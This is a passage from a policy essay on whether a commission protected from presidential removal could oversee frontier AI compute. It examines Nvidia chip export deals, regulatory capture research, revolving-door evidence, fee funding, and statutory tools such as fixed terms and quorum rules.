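The commitment argument fits the government's deals with the chip designer Nvidia especially well. In April 2025 the Trump administration barred Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. It later reversed course after Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from such sales (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 in return for a 25% cut. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers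 a year later that he had negotiated the figure directly with Trump. Huang said that Trump asked for 50%, he suggested 15%, and Trump decided on 25%.

The written rules came after the announcement. Five weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of license applications for the H200 and similar chips. According to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), a presidential proclamation put a 25% tariff on such chips when they enter the United States on their way to foreign customers. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government collects its share on imports. Nvidia wanted the sales, so it had little reason to challenge the arrangement in court.

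By November 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200 chips to Chinese firms. The House Foreign Affairs Committee said the buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the US military designates as Chinese military companies. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people familiar with the matter, that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

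The example commission could not have stopped any of this, because it has no power over exports. Its chip registry would not have tracked the chips to China either. A protected commission could have made a difference only if Congress had given it control of export licenses, and no commission design published so far makes that its main purpose. Members of such a commission could have refused to approve sales until they had assessed the military risk, and the president could not have dismissed them for it. They would also have had no use for the revenue. Their staff would have been harder to rush, but only if the members wanted a careful review.

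Even that commission would have left the president in charge of tariffs and trade talks with China. It also would not have controlled Beijing, which has limited deliveries through its own import licenses (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). An American refusal would therefore have kept fewer chips out of China, at least at first, than the number of approvals suggests.

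A protected commission might also have approved the sales on their merits. Huang said Trump saw them as an "opportunity for the United States", and Huang estimated the Chinese market that Nvidia had left behind at about $100 billion a year. The narrower objection to the revenue share is that once the government earns money from each license, it has a reason to grant the license that is unrelated to security. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the leading Democrat on the House committee on China, said of the 15% deal that export controls "aren't bargaining chips". The conflict of interest would grow if the government bought part of Nvidia, which Trump said in December 2026 he had thought about.

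### The limits on Fable 5

In 2026 the government also used export controls against a finished AI model. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that when Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed controls that forced the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. On 30 June the department lifted its limits on Fable 5 and another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, after reviewing national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Thomas writes that informal negotiations ended the restrictions on both companies, and that neither the developers nor, apparently, the government thought this improvised approach was working.

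Because the talks were informal, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic fixed a real danger, officials overestimated it, or the two sides struck some other bargain. A commission acting under a licensing law would normally have had to vote, give written reasons and defend them on appeal. Procedure alone wouldn't have stopped the president from firing members who disagreed with him. With removal protection, they could have kept the restrictions when he wanted to lift them, or lifted them when he wanted to punish the company.

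But the example commission licenses training runs, and Fable 5 had finished training, so the commission could have acted only if it had attached conditions to the training license, such as a duty to withdraw a model that later proved dangerous. The Commerce Department would have kept its export powers, so a president who disliked the commission's decision could have used those instead. Commerce could also act fast, whereas five members who must hold a hearing and agree on reasons might leave a dangerous model online for weeks, unless Congress let them issue emergency orders.

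### The dismissal of a nuclear regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is probably the closest existing model for a compute regulator. It licenses dangerous facilities before they operate and sends inspectors to check them. Its five members serve staggered five-year terms, and its statute contains the same removal clause as the FTC's.

In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) whose term ran until 2029. Hanson said the president had given no cause. Democrats had held three of the five seats, so his dismissal ended their majority and left the commission split 2–2. Three weeks earlier, Trump had signed an executive order telling the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months.

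The law protected Hanson from removal, but a court was unlikely to enforce that protection because in May the Supreme Court had suspended the reinstatement of two other dismissed officials in *Wilcox*. If courts had still enforced it, he would have kept one vote of five, and the opposing majority would have lasted until the next seat changed hands.

The executive order would have applied to the commission with or without removal protection, but protected members can resist such an order, or carry it out slowly, without risking their jobs. Supporters of nuclear power would see that ability as the problem, since they blame the NRC's caution for the small number of new reactors. Price, writing in the Yale Journal on Regulation, disagrees and hopes the political system will keep protecting the NRC's technical work now that the law does not. An AI commission that can say no would probably face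 the same complaint about delay from an industry that moves much faster than nuclear power.

### The FTC's statement on AI

Days after the *Slaughter* ruling, the FTC released an AI policy statement claiming that federal law may override some state AI laws. Branch treats the statement as an early sign of how commissioners behave when they know they can be fired. It parallels the administration's AI Action Plan, which calls for a more unified national approach, and an executive order against "woke AI" in government. It also departs from the FTC's usual practice. The agency's rule on business opportunities, for example, leaves state laws in place unless they directly conflict with it.

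The timing suggests that the loss of removal protection caused the change, but doesn't prove it. Trump had dismissed both Democratic commissioners more than a year earlier. Even if the courts had kept them in office, Khan's departure would have allowed a 3–2 Republican majority, chosen by the president and led by his chair, which could have published the same statement. Branch himself leaves open whether the statement reflects a lasting change or just this administration's view of the agency.

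Protection from removal would have kept two dissenters on the commission. They could have published their reasons, and a state defending its AI law in court could have quoted them. A dissent may matter a good deal when the commission issues a policy statement that courts need not follow, but it would matter much less when the commission approves a training run, because the approval takes effect at once.

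### What researchers have found

Economists have studied independence from politicians most closely in central banks. In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 developed countries from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, averaged about 3% inflation a year. Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent, averaged about 8%. Alesina and Summers found no clear link between independence and growth or unemployment, so countries did not seem to sacrifice growth or jobs for lower inflation.

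*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), by Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti, covers 72 countries. Legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where inflation tended to be higher when the head of the central bank was replaced more often. Legal independence seems to do little where governments find ways around it.

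Political pressure can also work on officials who are protected from removal. In *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed*, Thomas Drechsel collected records of personal contacts between presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016, and used President Nixon's pressure on Fed chair Arthur Burns to estimate the effects of such pressure. He found that it raised prices for years without a lasting benefit to the economy. Fed governors had removal protection throughout Nixon's presidency.

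There are several reasons to doubt that the central-bank results carry over to compute:

- **Feedback.** Governments publish inflation figures every month, so a central bank soon learns whether it is failing. A compute regulator is trying to prevent rare disasters, and years without one could mean good oversight or good luck.
- **Markets.** Investors can sell a country's bonds within minutes if they think politicians have taken over its central bank. No comparable market punishes a president for weakening AI safety rules, and share prices may well rise.
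- **Cause and effect.** The economist Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that a financial sector opposed to inflation produces both independent central banks and low inflation. If he is right, copying the legal structure without the political support would achieve little.

Price gives a recent example of political support protecting the Fed. When a US attorney opened a criminal investigation into the Fed's spending on a building renovation, Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, held up all Fed confirmations until the government dropped the investigation. A removal clause would not have stopped the investigation, and a new AI commission would start without allies like Tillis.

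Work on American agencies is less encouraging for defenders of removal protection, though most of it measures structure rather than results. Kirti Datla and Richard Revesz's *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)* (2013) examines seven features often associated with independence, including removal protection, fixed terms and party balance. It finds no single feature that every agency commonly called independent shares, and concludes that agencies lie along a spectrum. Jennifer Selin's *What Makes an Agency Independent?* (2015) codes 50 structural features of 321 federal agencies and uses a statistical model to reduce them to two scores, one for limits on who can hold the top jobs and one for limits on political review of the agency's policies. An agency can therefore have well-protected leaders but still need White House review of its rules.

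Neal Devins and David Lewis came closer to measuring behavior in a 2023 study. As Price summarizes it, they found little correlation between legal tenure protection and an agency's reputation for practical independence. This is probably the strongest evidence against the idea that a removal clause alone would produce an independent AI regulator.

Research from before 2025, however, can't show how commissioners behave once dismissals become routine. Presidents then almost never dismissed commissioners over policy, even at agencies like the SEC whose statutes have no removal clause. The research therefore compares protected officials with officials who had little reason to feel threatened, so one would expect it to find small differences. Too little time has passed since *Slaughter* for anyone to measure the effect of routine dismissals.

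### Who answers to the voters?

Roberts's main objection to independence is that it makes it hard for voters to know whom to blame. Compute policy involves large choices about growth, security and acceptable risk, and experts have no special claim to make those choices for everyone else. When the president can remove officials at will, a voter who dislikes the Nvidia deals knows who made them. If five commissioners had approved the sales by a 3–2 vote, the president could have blamed them and they could have blamed each other.

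But elections are a weak check on delayed harm, which is the source of the commitment problem. They are also a weak check on a second-term president, whom the Constitution bars from running again. And they work only if voters know what happened. Huang described his bargaining with Trump only because congressional committees questioned him in December 2026, about a year after the deal and a month after the midterm elections.

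Sotomayor replied that accountability is one of several constitutional values, along with stability and impartial administration. She also argued that a protected commission still answers to the president in many ways. He often names the chair, he can influence policy through the budget, and he can dismiss a member who neglects the job. The FTC's priorities shifted between the Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden administrations.

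Her second point is accurate, but the more a president can steer a protected commission by other means, the less that commission solves the commitment problem. Defenders of independence have to claim that protection leaves the president enough influence to keep the commission democratically accountable, while giving the commission enough distance to resist short-term temptation. That balance may exist for routine regulation, but it is harder to find for a decision like the H200 sales, where the president cared enough to negotiate the price himself.

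### National security

Compute is also a military and diplomatic resource, and the president has constitutional duties in both fields. A president negotiating with China may want to offer chips or withhold them, and a commission that controlled licenses could ruin the negotiation. It might also lack the intelligence reports needed to judge the stakes, or leak the ones it received. Caputo acknowledges a milder form of this problem, noting that independent bodies can reduce what lawyers call "energy in the executive", the ability to act quickly and decisively.

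The White House made a version of this argument in January 2026 against a bill that would have required licenses to export certain AI chips. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, shared a post saying the bill "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China" and added "Correct", ArcaMax reports.

Even the *Slaughter* dissenters accept part of this objection, since they would let courts protect the president's own role in war and foreign affairs. A commission with full control over chip exports would be much more likely to intrude on that role than one that licensed training runs in Texas, although presidents could call almost any AI decision a matter of national security.

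Nuclear export licensing offers one way to handle the overlap. Under a 1978 law, the NRC licenses exports of reactor fuel, but the president may override a refusal by executive order if he finds that refusing would seriously harm nonproliferation or national security. Congress can then block the export. In 1980 all five commissioners voted against sending fuel to the Tarapur reactors in India, and President Carter overrode them. The House voted to block the shipment, but the Senate allowed it, 48 to 46. Carter prevailed on a question of foreign policy, but he had to overrule his experts in public and defend the decision in Congress.

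That arrangement depends on commissioners who are willing to refuse. A president who can dismiss them may never need the override, because he can ask for approval in private and replace anyone who objects.

### Would Congress take the president's place?

Jamison, who favors independence, lends some support to Roberts's argument that protected officials come under the influence of Congress instead. He reports that some lawmakers dictate an agency's decisions, or remind its leaders, "You belong to us." Congress also controls agencies' budgets and can summon their leaders to hearings. Brian Feinstein and Todd Henderson have found that commissions increasingly draw their members from congressional staff, and Price thinks these appointees bring Congress's partisan habits with them.

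Giving Congress more influence over chip exports might have led to stricter controls. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 to advance the bill that Sacks opposed, according to Roll Call (2026), and in November it published the license files that revealed the H200 approvals. Its members come from both parties and don't share the president's interest in a particular deal. But these actions concerned sales to a foreign rival. Members may be far less strict about a data center that brings jobs to their own districts, and they are also open to lobbying by the companies.

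### Were commissions ever above politics?

Price doubts that *Slaughter* will change most commissions much, because they had already become partisan. Policy at the SEC, the Federal Communications Commission and the National Labor Relations Board swung back and forth as each president's appointees gained control. President Biden's appointees to the FTC pursued an ambitious progressive program with White House support, even though he could not dismiss them at will. Attorneys general have never had removal protection, but Price thinks that until the current administration they tried to keep their legal judgments independent.

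This is good evidence that a removal clause would not put neutral experts in charge of compute. An AI commission would probably divide along party lines too, at least once the parties settled on opposing views of AI.

But voting with one's party is different from obeying a president's instructions about a particular company. A commissioner can share the president's wish for light regulation and still refuse to delay a company's license because its chief executive criticized the president, or to approve a sale because the buyer offered the government a share. Removal protection probably matters most for such decisions. Price's example of the attorneys general supports this, since custom restrained presidents there, and his exception for the current administration suggests that little restraint remains when a president stops following custom.

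## Would independence protect compute oversight from industry pressure?

Companies put pressure on regulators too, and most of their methods work whether or not the president can dismiss a commissioner. Removal protection prevents a company from getting an official fired by complaining to the White House, but it does little about lobbying, the promise of future jobs, control over information, or funding.

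### What counts as capture

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture as regulation that is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the industry, where the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. This definition is stricter than common usage, since people often call a regulator captured when it makes a decision that an industry likes.

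Moss and Carpenter also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced the agency. Under weak capture, industry influence makes regulation worse than it could be but still better than no regulation. They suspect that strong capture is far less common, so signs of industry influence on an AI commission would usually be a reason to repair it rather than close it.

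### How companies gain influence

Lobbying is the most visible route for industry pressure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, as Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. Fortune (2026) found that these four companies, together with Alphabet and Microsoft, employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter, or more than one for every two members of Congress.

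Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI developers and investors to super PACs and groups that hide their donors before the 2026 midterms. That is nearly five times what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have spent on federal lobbying since the start of 2024. A commissioner with removal protection still needs Congress to fund the agency and leave its powers intact, so companies can weaken a commission through Congress without approaching the commissioners.

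Not all of this money is spent seeking weaker rules. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls and AI safety standards in the second quarter and met officials at the White House and the Commerce Department. Anthropic has publicly supported tight chip controls, while Nvidia has fought them.

Future jobs are a less visible influence. Officials who expect to move to a developer have a reason not to offend it. The general federal pay scale was capped at $197,200 in 2026, while the Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee. A few huge awards probably pull that average up, but the gap is still large. Four years' pay at the top of the federal scale is about half of one year's average stock award at OpenAI.

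Removal protection might reduce this temptation a little, because a commissioner who can be fired at any time has more reason to please future employers. But the effect would fade as the commissioner's term ran out, and it wouldn't extend to the engineers and inspectors, who do most of the work.

In compute oversight, dependence on companies for information may matter more than money or jobs. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, point out that outside evaluators currently see frontier models only when a company agrees, under a confidentiality agreement and one release at a time. Thomas adds that some of the relevant knowledge is tacit, so even full access to a developer's files would not reveal everything its engineers know. A commission with power to inspect data centers could demand more, but its staff would still have to understand what they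 found.

This dependence can distort policy even when nobody is corrupt. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how technology companies promote their own internal practices as "best practices", knowing that rivals with different systems or fewer resources will struggle to comply. Regulators who hear about such a standard mainly from the company that wrote it may adopt it because they believe it is the best one.

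The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and its own staff did not fully understand a new flight-control system on the plane. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Stronger protection from firing for the agency's leaders would not have given its engineers the information they lacked.

### Appeals to the president

Removal protection matters when a company appeals to a regulator's superiors. In July 2025 the Justice Department dismissed two senior antitrust officials, Roger Alford and William Rinner, after a dispute over a settlement that let Hewlett Packard Enterprise buy Juniper Networks. The department cited insubordination. Alford later said well-connected lobbyists had overridden the antitrust staff. A law that allowed dismissal only for neglect or misconduct would have given both men grounds to contest their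 dismissals, although insubordination might have counted as misconduct.

Such a law still leaves room for industry pressure, as an older dispute shows. In 2001 Curtis Hébert chaired the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which has all six features associated with independence. He told The New York Times that Kenneth Lay, the head of the energy trader Enron, had offered to support him as chair if he changed his views on electricity deregulation. Lay remembered the conversation differently. The law protected Hébert's seat on the commission but not his position as chair, and President George W. Bush later gave that position to Pat Wood, whom Lay had recommended. Hébert left the commission before his term ended.

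Commissioners lose a great deal of power when they lose the chair. Feinstein and Zaring (2024) describe in *Disappearing Commissioners* how chairs and the staff they supervise have taken control from other members, many of whom have resigned early. A company that wins over the chair of such a commission may not need to persuade anyone else.

Protection from removal can also help the industry. A president who wanted stricter compute rules could not dismiss captured members for consistently voting for developers, because that is not neglect of duty or malfeasance. Removal at will would allow this, but it would also let a company's ally in the White House dismiss strict members. Whether protection reduces capture therefore depends partly on whether the industry has more influence over the president or over the commission.

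### Do commissions decay with age?

The political scientist Marver Bernstein gave the classic account of how commissions lose their independence from industry. In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), he proposed that a commission passes through four stages:

1. In gestation, public anger over some abuse builds until Congress passes a law.
2. In youth, the new commission is eager but inexperienced, and it faces an industry with better lawyers.
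3. In maturity, the public and Congress have moved on, and the commission begins to see problems as the industry does.
4. In old age, it mostly protects existing companies, until a scandal starts the process again.

Bernstein thought independence made industry pressure worse. A commission kept at a distance from the president also lacks the president's support, and so has few allies except the companies it regulates.

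His theory was influential, but little systematic evidence supported it. Six years later, in *The Regulatory Process*, Bernstein himself complained that the idea of captured regulators had gained credence "partly by repetition" and that scholars had rarely studied in depth how industries influenced particular agencies.

In *Theories of Economic Regulation*, Posner (1974) used the history of the railroads to argue against Bernstein's life cycle theory. He cited evidence that the original Interstate Commerce Act was partly meant to prop up the railroads' cartels, and noted that later amendments seemed less favorable to them, the reverse of the order Bernstein described. The theory also could not predict which side a commission would take when it regulated competing industries, such as railroads and truckers, and agencies frequently served an industry's customers instead of the industry.

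Weingast (1978) tested the life-cycle theory against other theories using Congress's budget decisions for several agencies. His tentative results ruled it out. His own model predicts that producers will dominate an agency when voters stop caring about its work, but that the agency can recover if voters start caring again. If he is right, an AI commission would be most exposed to industry pressure during long periods when voters don't care about its work, whatever its age.

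### Stigler's trucks and the standard of proof

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, rather than capturing an agency that at first served the public. The state can subsidize them, hold back substitutes for their products, support their prices and, above all, keep out new competitors. Consumers rarely resist, because each loses too little to make a political fight worthwhile.

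Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks were taking business from railroads, mainly on short routes, so railroads wanted low limits. He expected stricter limits in states where the average rail haul was short, and looser ones where farmers owned many trucks or the roads were good. Across the 48 states, these three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks. Each additional 100 miles of average rail haul went with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher.

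The result fits his theory but is weaker than he suggested. For six-wheel trucks, the three factors explained only about a quarter of the variation, and the effect of road quality was not statistically significant. A correlation between rail hauls and weight limits also doesn't show what the railroads did to get those limits.

Carpenter and Moss object to that last step in particular. Stigler thought that researchers should infer a law's purpose from who gains by it, but almost every regulation benefits somebody. They argue that a persuasive charge of capture needs an account of the public interest that others could prove wrong, evidence that policy moved away from that interest toward the industry's, and evidence that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of the shift.

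Few cases meet that standard. The closest may be the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares and, as Stigler noted, had not let any new trunk airline start since 1938. Even there, Carpenter and Moss consider the proof of the airlines' role incomplete. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* takes this as an admission that probably no case satisfies the definition without controversy. Carpenter and Moss acknowledge that such a demanding standard will miss some real capture.

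The aviation board is still an awkward example for defenders of independence, because its members had the same removal protection as the FTC's. But the board's recovery did not require dismissals either. President Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn as chair in 1977, Kahn opened the industry to competition, and Congress passed a law in 1978 phasing out the board's control of routes and fares.

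### What happens when officials join the industry?

Like a licensing commission, patent examiners approve or reject applications one at a time. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US examiners approved roughly 10 percentage points more of the applications from law firms that later hired them than of other applications. Examiners were also more lenient toward other firms where they might have hoped to work, and the patents they granted through this leniency attracted fewer later citations, a sign of lower quality.

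These examiners were civil servants with legal protection against arbitrary dismissal, so job security did not remove the temptation.

But the prospect of a private job can also make officials stricter. Ed deHaan and colleagues, in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases over false accounting. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had generally pursued their cases more aggressively, although there were some signs of the opposite among those based in Washington. Posner had anticipated this result, reasoning that officials have a motive to do agency work well because it can raise their later earnings.

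The two findings are compatible because trial lawyers impress future employers by winning cases, while patent examiners can please them by granting patents. Similarly, inspectors who uncovered a hidden training run might improve their job prospects, but officials who refused licenses might harm theirs. The compute commission's greatest risk from the revolving door is therefore probably in licensing.

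Lenient regulation can also have other causes. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal and colleagues, studied state-chartered banks that state and federal examiners inspected in turn on a fixed schedule, so the comparison did not depend on which banks were in trouble. Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. The study linked the gap to state examiners' concern for the local economy and partly to their smaller resources. It found no support for the revolving door as an explanation.

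### How would capture look in compute oversight?

Suppose the example commission raises its licensing threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 operations after developers lobby for a year. The change could be a sign of capture, or the commission could just be keeping the threshold up to date, since frontier training runs are growing fast. To judge the change, outsiders would need to know whether models trained with between 10^26 and 10^27 operations were dangerous, and the developers who wanted the change would hold much of that evidence. Nvidia's bargaining over chip sales to China was easier to criticize because the government took a share of the revenue.

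Strict rules could serve an industry too. Stigler would expect leading developers to favor licenses that newcomers cannot get. Thomas doubts that this is a serious danger at the frontier, where training already costs billions of dollars and compliance adds little. His argument is convincing for a high threshold, but less so for one as low as ControlAI's. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator partly because companies would shape its rules, but it concedes that large technology firms have often exploited existing regulation instead of seeking new barriers.

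The companies' interests also conflict, which gives a commission some protection. Nvidia sells more chips if many developers can train large models, whereas a leading developer may prefer fewer rivals. Cloud companies would rather not police their customers, but developers might be happy to let them do it. A commission could use one company's engineers to check another's claims. This would help least where the whole industry agreed, such as on keeping inspectors out of data centers.

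Bernstein wrote that safety regulators and companies tend to develop a shared view of the public interest because no company wants to build an unsafe reactor, and that rapidly changing technology blurs the line between regulating an industry and promoting it. Frontier AI developers also want to avoid a disaster, but competition may lead them to accept more risk than the public would. A friendly regulator could mistake their sincere concern about safety for agreement on how much risk to take.

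### When the industry pays the regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. They pay an annual fee of about $5 million for each operating reactor, plus hourly fees when staff review their applications. They cannot withhold the money if they dislike a decision, and they cannot choose another regulator. Even with these fees, Congress decides how much the commission may spend.

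The fees give the industry a persuasive complaint about cost to take to Congress. A 2019 law capped the annual fee for operating reactors and limited the commission's overhead. In 2024 Congress ordered lower hourly charges for companies seeking approval of advanced reactors, and told the commission to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. Both laws passed with broad bipartisan support. By Carpenter and Moss's standard they don't prove capture, because elected legislators may reasonably have wanted cheaper licensing, but they show that a regulator funded by fees is still exposed to pressure over money.

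A regulator funded by fees is more vulnerable to industry pressure when the companies that pay them can switch to another regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Office of Thrift Supervision competed with other agencies to supervise banks. A Senate investigation found that fees from one bank, Washington Mutual, made up 12 to 15% of the office's revenue. The office supervised Washington Mutual leniently, the bank failed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the office.

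A compute commission would fall between these two cases. Companies could not choose another federal regulator, but only a few would fund the commission. If five companies split a $200 million budget equally, each would pay $40 million, and the commission would lose a fifth of its income if one moved its training abroad. Congress could reduce the companies' leverage by setting a fee formula and covering any shortfall from general taxes. Nguyen and colleagues also want to bar AI companies from funding the writing of safety standards, while letting them pay for shared testing tools.

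### Which remedies work?

The usual remedy for the revolving door is a cooling-off period. Federal law bars senior officials from lobbying their former agency for a year, but it generally lets them take a job with a company they regulated. A stricter rule bars senior bank examiners, for one year after they leave, from working for a bank they recently examined. Congress could apply the same rule to staff who license training runs.

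Limits on later employment also have drawbacks. *Revolving Door Laws and State Public Utility Commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011) compared commissioners in states with and without them. Commissioners under the limits were less likely to move to private companies afterwards, but they also had less expertise and served for shorter periods. These drawbacks would be greater in AI, where pay is higher and experts' knowledge becomes more outdated during a year away from the field. A short ban for officials who decide individual cases, on full pay if necessary, would probably do less damage than a long ban for everyone.

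Publishing officials' contacts with companies costs much less. After the 2008 crisis, federal agencies published logs of their meetings about the Volcker Rule, which limits banks' trading with their own money. The law professor Kimberly Krawiec used them in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* (2013) to show that banks, their trade groups and their lawyers accounted for more than three-quarters of the meetings. The logs exposed the imbalance but did not correct it. Similar records for an AI commission would help outsiders gather evidence of what the industry did, which is one of the things Carpenter and Moss's standard requires.

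To balance utilities' arguments, many states pay a public advocate to represent consumers before utility commissions. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller, in *The Impact of Consumer Advocates on Regulatory Policy in the Electric Utility Sector* (2014), found that commissions in states with an advocate made decisions more favorable to consumers. An advocate for AI safety would have a harder job because electricity customers share an interest in lower bills, while the public disagrees about how much AI risk to accept. The advocate would also need a legal right to see companies' confidential data, since the companies would otherwise know far more.

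Hiring skilled in-house staff would do the most to reduce the commission's dependence on companies' information. The banking study linked weaker resources to lenient supervision, which gives some support for spending on staff, although it did not test the effect of hiring more experts. Congress already lets the SEC and the bank regulators pay above the general federal scale, and it could let the commission do the same. The commission still could not match OpenAI's stock awards, but it could offer unusual access to several companies' systems and a career that doesn't depend on any of them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rotates the inspectors it stations at power plants so that they don't grow too close to the people they oversee.

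*Slaughter* does not rule out any of the four remedies, because Congress can adopt them all without protecting the commission's members from removal. But a president who can dismiss the members can also choose a chair who leaves technical posts empty, and the commission would soon depend on the companies' engineers again.

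## What protection can Congress still write into a law creating an AI regulator?

Congress can no longer give removal protection to federal officials who license models or fine companies, but it can still make overriding them slower, harder or more public for a president or a company. None of the leading AI bills in Congress would create an independent commission. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at any time.

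### Fixed terms

Congress can still give commissioners fixed terms, but a fixed term no longer prevents the president from dismissing them. In a *Slaughter* footnote, the Supreme Court explained why James Madison proposed a fixed term for the comptroller of the Treasury in 1789. Madison wanted the comptroller to depend both on the president, who could dismiss him, and on the Senate, which would have to approve him again for each new term.

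An AI law could set fixed terms for the regulator's leaders, so that they would need Senate confirmation again to stay past a set date. This works only if the appointment ends on that date. FTC commissioners stay on until a successor takes office, so a president who is happy with a member whose term has expired doesn't have to go back to the Senate. Without that holdover rule, the seat would become vacant, which would give the president a reason to nominate someone but also an easy way to shrink the commission by not nominating anyone.

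A fixed term offers little protection against a president determined to replace an official. Congress gave FBI directors a ten-year term in 1976, but President Clinton dismissed William Sessions in 1993 and President Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017. Christopher Wray resigned in January 2025, with more than two years left in his term, after Trump announced a replacement.

Congress could also make the president explain a dismissal before it takes effect. The law on inspectors general, who look for waste and misconduct inside agencies, requires 30 days' notice to Congress with detailed reasons. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving notice. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate them because he could give notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. *Slaughter* makes even this rule less secure, since a president who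 must wait 30 days cannot quite remove officials at will.

### Party balance and a quorum rule

A limit on how many commission members may come from one party does not keep the other seats filled. Congress could strengthen the limit with a quorum rule, which sets how many members the commission needs to act. The National Labor Relations Board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, each need three of their five members.

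Suppose the example commission could have no more than three members from one party, like the FTC, and needed at least four members in office to change thresholds or decide licenses. Any four members would then include at least one from outside the largest party. A president who dismissed both minority members could not use the commission against a company he disliked until the Senate had confirmed someone from outside his party. The rule should count members in office, not members present, or a single minority member could stop all business by staying away.

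This protection is weak because many presidents would be glad to see the commission stop working. When Trump dismissed a Democratic member of the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board was left with two members and could not decide cases for most of that year. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, had no quorum from 2017 to 2022 and built up a backlog of about 3,800 cases.

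The effect of a quorum rule on AI therefore depends on what the law lets developers do while the commission lacks a quorum. If the law treats an application as approved after 90 days without a decision, a president can end licensing by dismissing two commissioners. If no training run may start without a license, the same dismissals would stop new frontier training in the United States, and developers would press the president to fill the seats. If Congress thinks that too drastic, it could let each developer start runs no larger than its last licensed one until the commission has a quorum again. Frontier compute is doubling every six months, so that limit would soon constrain developers.

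A president could get around the rule by nominating an independent, or a member of the other party who agrees with him. He generally could not install acting members, because the law on temporary appointments excludes most multimember commissions. But the commissioners could delegate powers to staff before losing their quorum, as the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission did in 2017 for some of its routine work. In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court rejected a more ambitious attempt by the labor board, whose two remaining members had continued for 27 months under an earlier delegation. The ruling undermined almost 600 decisions. An AI law could forbid the commission to delegate its licensing and threshold powers.

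Ordinary quorum rules are legally safe. A quorum of four out of five, combined with a party limit, is less clearly safe. The president could argue that Congress is punishing him for dismissals that the Constitution allows, and that the party limit restricts his choice of nominees. Congress could answer that he remains free to dismiss anyone, and that it has never had to let two or three people run a five-member body. The Supreme Court has not ruled on party limits, and in 1993 the federal appeals court in Washington declined to decide a challenge to the Federal Election Commission's limit.

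That commission also often deadlocks because most of its important actions require agreement between parties. They need four votes, and no party can hold more than three of the six seats. The AI commission would avoid this if it needed four members in office but only a simple majority to decide.

### Funding outside the yearly budget

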